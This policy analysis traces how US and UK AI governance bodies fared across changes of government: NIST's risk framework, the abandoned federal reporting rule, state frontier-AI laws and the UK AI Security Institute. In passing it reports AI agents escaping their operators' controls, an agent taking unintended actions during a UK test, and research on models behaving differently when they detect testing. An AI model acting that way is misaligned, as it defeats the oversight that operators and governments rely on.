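Congress ordered NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a large defence law. Trump vetoed that law for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI. The framework was due two years after the law's enactment, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late.

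The Act also lists properties of AI systems that the framework must define, including safety, privacy, fairness and bias. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* records that a second law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, repeated the call for a framework. An administration that wanted no federal framework would therefore have to ignore or repeal two statutes.

NIST's duty to update the framework is much weaker than the EPA's duties under the Clean Air Act. It has no deadline, and the statute that imposes it has no citizen-suit provision. If NIST did not revise the text for ten years, a court would probably not order a new edition.

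NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to use AI software to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. The four functions would involve roughly these steps:

- Govern: the hospital decides who is responsible for the software and how much risk it will accept. This function covers all its AI systems.
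- Map: staff write down what the software is for and whom it could harm, such as a patient whose urgent scan ends up at the back of the queue.
- Measure: they test how often the software is wrong and whether some groups of patients get worse results, and they keep testing after installation.
- Manage: they decide which problems to fix first, and when to switch the software off.

NIST breaks each function down into more detailed tasks, but it sets no pass mark and does not check whether anyone follows them.

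In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It applies the framework's four functions to 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include confident but false answers, help with making chemical or biological weapons, harmful bias, environmental costs and damage to the reliability of public information. Only Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write the profile, whereas a statute required the framework.

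### The instruction to remove three topics

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration's reason was that AI bought by the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

On a narrow reading, the instruction affects little of the text. One category under "govern" covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, and a task under "measure" covers the environmental impact of training models. NIST could rewrite both and leave the four functions as they are. Read more broadly, the instruction would also affect the generative AI profile, which has sections on environmental impacts and public information. In either case, the statute limits the changes because it still requires NIST to define fairness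 and bias.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised version in the more than 16 months since. In March 2026, it presented slides to its advisory committee that listed the revision under future work (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that version 1.0 "is being revised". The page also announces a concept note, released on 7 April 2026, for a new profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency renamed in September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

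The delay may simply reflect the time NIST needs for consultation. For the first version, it issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and the statute requires it to keep working with outside organisations. But the framework becomes less useful as it ages. NIST finished it two months after the public release of ChatGPT and long before companies were running AI agents for hours with little supervision. If the new edition takes several more years, going out of date could damage the framework more than the deletions.

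### Which guidance stayed in draft

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. That April, the White House budget office replaced its instructions on agencies' use of AI. But NIST does not seem to have withdrawn any of its finished guidance, including the generative AI profile.

Unfinished guidance fared worse. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US institute issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft set out voluntary practices for preventing people from using powerful models to cause serious harm, and two new appendices applied them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gave 15 March as the deadline for comments.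 NIST's request for comments described the draft as a response to two provisions of Biden's order, but Trump revoked that order before the comment period ended.

NIST seems never to have published a final version of the draft, AI 800-1, which covered what developers should do to prevent misuse. The March 2026 slides list AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not AI 800-1. Those three documents are about measuring what a model does, and they cover automated tests, statistical models for evaluation, and monitoring after a model is in use. NIST could drop AI 800-1 without giving reasons because nobody had a legal right to a final version.

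NIST has kept producing guidance on measurement and security. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft of a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of AI systems. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft report on attacks against AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. Both drafts would have fitted easily into NIST's programme under Biden.

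### How other people's laws anchor the text

A voluntary document becomes harder to discard once others build rules around it. *Incentives or Obligations?*, by Rafal Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes how several states have done this with NIST's framework or with outside standards in general. The table gives the key wording.

| State law | Wording | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
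|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or another "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems" | Businesses using AI for important decisions had to have a matching programme, which also gave them a defence | Repealed and replaced in May 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | A defendant that "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | A defence if the defendant finds its own violation through an internal review | In force |
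| California's SB 53 (2025) | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Large developers must publish how they use such standards | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | How a developer will "handle" outside standards | Large developers must publish their approach | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Montana has a narrower law, under which operators that use AI in critical infrastructure must consider outside standards when they manage its risks.

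The Texas wording ties the state's law to whatever NIST publishes next. If NIST removes topics from the generative AI profile, the standard for a defence in Texas changes without a vote in the legislature. The law gives businesses a reason to want NIST to keep the profile, but it does not protect the profile's contents. That reason is limited, because a business could follow ISO 42001 or another recognised framework instead.

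The federal switch to the term "super intelligence" could also cause some trouble, although according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it left legal definitions unchanged for now. The Texas law cites the NIST profile by its full title, so if NIST renamed the profile, a defendant would have to argue that the renamed edition counts as the most recent version. A court would probably accept that argument.

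State laws that give NIST's framework legal weight can also be repealed, as happened in Colorado. Under the state's 2024 law, a business could show it had taken "reasonable care" by running a risk programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators delayed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists what the new version dropped, including the required risk programmes and the duty to prevent discrimination by AI systems.

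Federal pressure played some part in this. Trump's December 2025 order to limit state AI laws named Colorado's, and the federal government joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against the law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. But Colorado politicians were unhappy with the law from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in 2024 and called a special session in 2025 partly to consider amending it.

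Fryc argues that the framework matters even in states without such laws, because courts look at industry standards when they decide whether a company was careless. That principle is well established, but the negligence cases he cites involve a school district and a cruise line, so they don't show that judges have started to use NIST's framework this way. His argument is a reasonable prediction about AI cases, and companies' lawyers may act on it before any court does.

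Contracts that cite the framework could also help keep its text in place, but most private contracts are not public, so it is hard to know how many do. Federal purchasing would be easier to track. In May 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026). A 2024 version also called for model contract language committing suppliers to practices consistent with the framework. Neither version has become law.

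### How the reporting requirement worked

No AI statute let the Biden administration demand information from developers, so it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government manage industries important to national defence. One section allows the government to survey companies about what they can produce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, regularly uses this section to study industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

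Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Biden's order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to use this authority to collect information on powerful AI models. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

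A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, just over the threshold. Probably no model on the market had reached the threshold in October 2023, but the order also applied to companies that intended to train a model that would.

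Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their training activities, and how they protected them against theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how they kept them secure
- the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a covered model, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days. The government would therefore know about most clusters powerful enough to train such a model in a few weeks.

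The department sent out its first surveys in January 2024. It has never published the answers, which the Defense Production Act generally keeps confidential, so it is hard to say how useful they were.

The department needed a rule to make the surveys a regular duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in September, more than ten months after Biden's order. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they planned to train a covered model or acquire a covered computing cluster in the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15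 companies at first.

Supporters could point out that the government was only asking for information, under a law that already allowed surveys. Critics thought the administration was stretching a law meant for defence production to justify continuing oversight of a commercial technology. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so the department published its proposal knowing that the scheme might last only a few more months.

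### What ended on 20 January 2025

The revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to collect reports on an ongoing basis and removed the thresholds for who had to report. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so the Commerce Department could have continued surveys under its general powers, but it had no reason to because the new president had just rejected the policy.

The proposed rule had never taken effect. Its main basis was the order, alongside the Defense Production Act (Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The public comment period had closed on 11 October 2024. On 20 January Trump also told agencies to stop issuing rules until his appointees had reviewed them. The administration could leave the proposal unfinished without having to repeal it.

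### Whether a final rule would have lasted

A final reporting rule would have stayed in force after Biden's order was revoked, because it would also have been based on the Defense Production Act. Companies would have had to keep reporting until the Commerce Department repealed the rule through new rulemaking.

That would have taken longer than signing an order, but perhaps not very long. Rules under the Defense Production Act follow their own procedure, which normally requires 30 days for comments but allows exceptions in urgent cases. It is also unclear who could have sued over a repeal. A company is not harmed when it no longer has to send reports, and the public never had a right to see them. The EPA's rules have had much better defenders in court, including states and environmental groups whose members breathe the polluted air.

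Congress could have acted even faster. The Congressional Review Act allowed the new Republican Congress to cancel rules issued since about August 2024 and block similar ones in future. The department did not propose its rule until September, so Congress could have cancelled any final version. If it had, the rule's supporters would have been worse off than if the rule had remained a proposal, because a future president can still start again.

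The department would have avoided this danger if it had issued a final rule by early summer 2024. It would have had to publish its proposal within about six months of Biden's order, which seems difficult but not impossible for a rule affecting about 15 companies.

The table applies the survival measures to the framework and the reporting requirement. It leaves out budget and staff, which are better measures of organisations than of documents or rules.

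| Measure | NIST's framework, December 2026 | Reporting requirement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Full: statute and text both in place | None: order revoked, rule never finished |
| Function | Partial: still in wide use, but ageing | Low: no federal duty to report, though state laws cover part of the work |
| Independence | Partial: White House told NIST which topics to remove | None |
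| Published output | Partial: new profile begun, main text not revised | None: the reports were never public |

### State laws as replacements

Nobody has rebuilt the 2023 requirement, but six later measures do parts of its job. The table compares them.

| Measure | Legal force | What government gets | What is missing compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statute, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, regular summaries of some risks | Notice of planned training and of large computing clusters |
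| New York's RAISE Act | Statute, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and faster incident reports | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Statute, from January 2027 | Independent audits of large developers from 2028 | The same |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Access to new models before release | Any duty to report, and notice before training |
| Export controls | Binding when the Commerce Department applies them | Power to force a model off the market | Regular information |
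| September 2026 accord | Voluntary | Companies' promises on internal safety teams and outside auditors | Any duty to report |

SB 53 comes closest to the old requirement. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The federal surveys had no equivalent of the published plans or the incident deadline.

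However, SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state what they plan to train, so California would normally learn about a new model after the developer had built it. The reports go to a state office that has no access to classified information about threats, though the office may pass incident reports to the federal government.

SB 53's fixed computing threshold is a weakness, as it was in Biden's order. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a limit set in 2023 will miss more of the models it was meant to cover unless legislators update it.

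New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor could find problems that a company left out of its reports, which the Commerce Department could not easily do with a survey.

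A president cannot revoke these state laws. Trump's December 2025 order directed federal officials to oppose them, but removing one takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a vote in the state. Colorado's legislators repealed their law within months of that order, so formal protection against a president may do little to preserve a law that has few supporters in its own state.

### The federal measures of 2026

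Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials can then test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results, as they had to under the 2023 requirement. But this access comes much later in a model's development. Under the proposed rule, the government would have heard about a large training run up to six months before it began, when there was still time to ask how the developer would protect the model from theft.

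On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The 2023 requirement gave the government no power to stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims one. A developer that refuses the voluntary access now has reason to worry about what the department might do.

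However, export controls are a poor substitute for regular reports. Officials have to know that a model is dangerous before they can decide to restrict it, and the 2023 requirement was designed to provide that kind of information. It also had published thresholds, so companies could work out whether they had to report, whereas in 2026 they had no public test for which models the government would restrict.

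In the voluntary practices issued in October, NIST, NSA and CISA also asked companies to tell the government when an AI agent escapes its operator's controls. Biden's order did not specifically require companies to report this. But a company that doesn't report an escape today breaks no federal rule, whereas one that ignored a survey under the Defense Production Act risked a fine or prosecution.

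The latest measure is an accord that technology executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may learn more about a company than the old surveys would have revealed, but the accord does not legally require anyone to pass their findings to the government.

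## Judging the AI institutes in Britain and other countries

Britain's AI Safety Institute had the same legal weakness as the American one. Ministers created it by their own decision in November 2023, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, so a later government could close it without asking Parliament. Labour won power in July 2024, and by December 2026 the institute had a new name, about three times as many technical staff as before the election, and a promise of an extra £120 million.

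### What Labour did with the institute

The idea for the institute came from a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The government first set aside £100 million for a task force, which became the institute.

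In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported more than 100 in its accounts for the year to March 2026. By then the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

Labour shelved some of the AI projects it inherited but kept the institute's funding. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had not budgeted for them. The institute's extra £120 million came in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money would pay for testing, research and technical standards.

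The institute also outlasted several of the ministers responsible for it. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, in September 2025. A year later, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister.

### From Safety to Security

Kyle announced at a security conference in Munich in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, four months before the Americans renamed theirs. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) attributes the change to a focus on serious national security and crime risks. SecurityInformed reported that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would also work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. Kyle's department also said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech.

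The change narrowed the institute's remit less than it seemed to. Later in 2025 the institute published a study finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, a subject only loosely connected to crime or defence. It also studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In November 2026 its directors warned Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, a concern close to the one that led Sunak to create the institute.

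The links with security agencies are more substantial. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, described the institute as working alongside the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute and the centre are now helping to plan how the government would respond to a serious incident involving AI agents.

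### Publishing and access to models

The institute publishes regularly, though The New York Times reports that it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from two years of testing. In May 2026 the institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

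The institute has also published bad news about itself. In the summer of 2026, during one of its tests in an environment with internet access, an AI agent took actions its operators had not intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, and released the results.

The institute's access to new models has been less secure, because it relies on voluntary agreements with their developers. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

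In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

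The White House dropped its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. So far, the most direct threat to the institute's function has come from a foreign government, and British voters and ministers had little control over it.

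### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a law would follow within about a year. The law was meant to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, with more freedom from ministers.

Neither change has happened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute still needed legislation before it could compel a company to share a model. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published their warning, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, on the institute's website, which still describes the institute as a research organisation within DSIT.

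The government is instead working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not passed a year after its introduction in November 2025. The bill covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider adding ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. This could give the institute more information but would not establish it in law.

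A British law might not have prevented the interruption in September either. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced opposite demands from the British and American governments, and they had more to fear from the American one, which had forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June.

The table scores the institute just before the change of government and in December 2026.

| Measure | July 2024 | December 2026 |
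|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Full: created by ministers, with no statute | Full: renamed, still no statute |
| Budget | Full: founding money in place | Full: increase announced in October 2026 |
| Staff and leadership | Full: just over 30 technical staff in May | Full: more than 100 technical staff and permanent directors |
| Function | Full: tests advanced models | Full: still tests them, after a 17-day interruption |
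| Independence | Partial: part of a government department | Partial: same position, with close ties to the prime minister's office |
| Published output | Full: first test results released | Full: regular reports, though much research stays private |

Independence is the hardest of these to score. Until September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In their letter to Burnham, the directors described current safety methods as significantly limited, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter supported a policy he was about to announce, so a published finding that embarrassed ministers would be much better evidence of independence.

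### Why a body without a statute grew

The simplest explanation for the institute's survival is that Labour was never hostile to it. In February 2024, while still in opposition, Kyle said Labour would force companies to share their test results, so his complaint was that the existing arrangements were too weak. Burnham later gave Sunak credit for founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This doesn't explain why the institute grew, since a friendly government can easily leave a small office at its old size, particularly when money is short.

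Continuity among officials probably helped too. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes, and several people who had built the institute moved closer to the centre of government. Oliver Ilott, the institute's first director, now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was one of the institute's two directors by November 2026. When Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons, she became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

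These people could explain the institute's work to each new minister and argue for more money, but they could not have overruled a minister who wanted to close it. The American institute also kept its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, through the change of government, but its yearly appropriation did not grow.

The institute's usefulness to ministers is the best explanation for its growth. Britain has few frontier AI developers apart from Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. Testing gives ministers information about foreign models that they would otherwise have to take on trust, and gives Britain something to offer other governments. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

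The timing fits this explanation, since the announcement of £120 million followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents got out of their operators' control. However, usefulness did not bring the American institute a larger appropriation in 2026, even though the American administration also wanted testing. Part of the difference may be who controls the money. British ministers can usually get Parliament to approve the budget of a body they find useful, while American officials have to persuade Congress. British ministers can easily expand such a body for the same reason that they can easily close it.

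James and colleagues found that British ministers tend to close agencies their predecessors created, but their study covered only executive agencies. The institute has never been one, so its growth does not contradict their finding. DSIT's recent record fits the finding better. It absorbed two executive agencies, Building Digital UK in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026, and both count as terminated under the definition used here.

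The institute was already part of the department and had no separate status to lose. Kyle could also make his mark on it with little effort by changing its name and priorities. One surviving institute is weak evidence against a general tendency, and this one has not yet faced a government that opposed its purpose. The next British general election is due by August 2029.

### Money and staff compared with the US institute

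Recent reports give very different figures for how much better funded the British institute is, mainly because they count the American money differently.

| Source | British figure | American figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | Annual budget | About $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | Almost six |
| ABC News, November 2026 | Annual budget | $10 million appropriation, without the loan | About eight |
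| Industry group, February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Ten |

A British budget of about $85 million a year would fit both of the first two ratios, since it is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million. Transformer therefore gives the better comparison of what the two institutes could spend in 2026, while the Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives the better comparison of their regular funding.

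The claim of ten times the money came from the Software & Information Industry Association, in a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), which Senator Young's office released. The association was supporting a bill to strengthen the American institute, so it had a reason to stress the gap. The New York Times compares £360 million (about $480 million) of British government money with roughly $10 million for the American institute. The American figure is for one year, while the British one must cover several, so dividing one by the other would greatly exaggerate the difference.

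The gap will widen once the new British money arrives. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the £120 million at $161 million. If the institute spent this evenly over three years on top of its current budget, it would have about $139 million a year, roughly 14 times the American appropriation.

The difference in staff is smaller. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many people as the American one, while the industry association again claimed ten times as many. The British count depends on whether it includes the AI Security Institute's policy and operations teams or only its technical staff, of whom it lists more than 100. Both institutes struggle to compete with AI companies on pay. The British one pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leaders, and some of its staff turned down offers worth millions.

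The larger institute also has more public results. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one. This probably understates the American contribution, since companies choose what to include and the White House had restricted the American institute's own reports. But it suggests that the British institute's funding has produced testing that developers find useful.

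### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics laboratory. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which led to his impeachment and removal. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the June 2025 presidential election.

The institute gained a legal basis during the crisis, when the National Assembly passed a general law on AI on 26 December 2024. One article of the law allows the science minister to run an AI safety research institute. Legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the institute's supporters did not need to find time for a separate bill. Lee's party held a majority in the assembly, so it had voted for this legal basis before he took office.

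The Korean institute kept working after the election and took part in an international test of AI agents in July 2025. South Korea's AI law, which came into force in January 2026, permits an institute but does not require one, so it protects the Korean body less than a list of duties would. Like Britain, South Korea shows that an institute can survive a change of party when the new government already supports it.

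Canada offers weaker evidence, because its prime minister changed but its governing party did not. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government opened the Canadian institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who soon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. The institute nevertheless continued, and it joined the same test of AI agents that July. A party that had opposed its creation might have closed it.

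### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier. The network is not based on a treaty, so any member can stop taking part without breaking a legal commitment.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member. The new name describes much of the network's earlier activity, since its main practical work was joint testing, including of how models behave in different languages. But it left out the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

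Technical cooperation has held up better than the shared language about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. However, two months later, membership of the network did not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold their models from the British institute. Testing resumed only after the British government worked directly with the developers and Washington.

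## Choosing a design that can outlast its founders

Britain's institute grew without a statute because ministers from both main parties wanted its work. Founders who expect the next government to be hostile can't rely on that support, and they rarely have time to build every protection into a new body. The choices below are for founders with a few months before the political opening closes.

Three proposals to codify the US institute show what these choices look like in legal text. The first is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June 2026 in the form set out in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the second, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in February 2026. The third, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great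 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

### Act now or wait for a statute

An executive or department order can give founders a working body within weeks. Staff can start testing, companies can sign agreements, and legislators who later consider a statute can judge an office that already exists. But a successor can undo the order just as quickly. Lewis's estimates suggest that a statute roughly halves the risk of closure, but founders who wait for one may end up with nothing.

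Supporters of the US institute have already failed once to write it into law. In 2024 the same House committee approved a bill for an AI centre, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. The bill would have authorised $10 million. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on 18 December. The bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

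It is usually best to set up the body by order and also have a short statutory text ready for the next bill that Congress has to pass. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the yearly defence bill as one of the few such bills. The bill for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. Congress used an earlier defence bill to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center its legal basis, according to Lawfare, and another to order NIST's risk framework.

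A short text is easier to attach to a bill than a long one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American draft combined codification with a three-year ban on some state AI laws. Democrats objected to the ban, while Republicans said the draft's regulation could hold back innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Transformer reported that by July the ban had nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Founders with little time should ask for a sentence requiring the body to exist and a duty to produce something specific by a specific date.

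Another House bill from 2026, H.R. 8516, tells NIST to create the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. The commerce secretary could argue that a lean budget left no money for it. The bill the committee approved has no such condition.

### A new body or a unit of an old one

A unit inside an existing agency can use its parent's lawyers, hiring powers and reputation from the first day. A separate agency has to build all of these and is an obvious target while it does. However, it has its own leader and budget, so a parent department can't quietly move its staff to other work.

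The parent body's purpose can also conflict with the unit's. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving the US institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with ensuring safety. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

The committee's bill would keep the centre in NIST and let the commerce secretary study a move. The Great American draft would put it in the Commerce Department without placing it in NIST.

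Founders who have only months should usually start the new body inside a technical agency that has its own statute and a record of similar work, and ask for a separate budget line at the same time. A separate line will be easier for opponents to attack, but they will have to do so in public.

### Yearly money or independent funding

Funding a body through yearly appropriations gives legislators regular influence over it, and some may come to defend it. But a hostile majority can close the body by leaving it out of one spending bill, as happened to the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Independent funding avoids the yearly vote, which helped Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation keep investing under a government that wanted to abolish it.

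Independent funding protects a body best when the money arrives automatically. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got its money by having its director request it, and hostile directors requested little or nothing. The Great American draft has a similar weakness. The centre's director "may" charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors the centre licenses, and may spend the money without a further appropriation. A director who wanted a smaller centre could charge no fees.

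Fees would also make the centre partly dependent on the companies it tests. The draft reduces this problem by limiting fees to the centre's costs and requiring the director to set them through public rulemaking, so a company couldn't negotiate its own rate.

Most founders won't secure independent funding in a few months. An appropriation that doesn't expire at the end of the year is an easier request, and the Great American draft also includes one. A body with a year's money in reserve can survive one hostile budget, unless Congress cancels the reserve.

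### A broad or narrow mission

A broad mission lets a body adapt as its field changes and gives more people a reason to use its work. It also makes conversion easier. The Senate bill gives the centre 17 functions, which range from testing methods to a list of occupations that need AI training and ways for the government to use AI against fraud. A hostile commerce secretary could put most of the staff on the uncontroversial functions and still claim to be following the law.

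A narrow mission is easier to enforce but goes out of date sooner. The committee's bill names seven security threats, including tampering with models and "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), but withdrew the proposal.

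The committee did accept three other additions, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, covering standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Few legislators would have listed the last of these in 2023, which shows how quickly a fixed list can become outdated.

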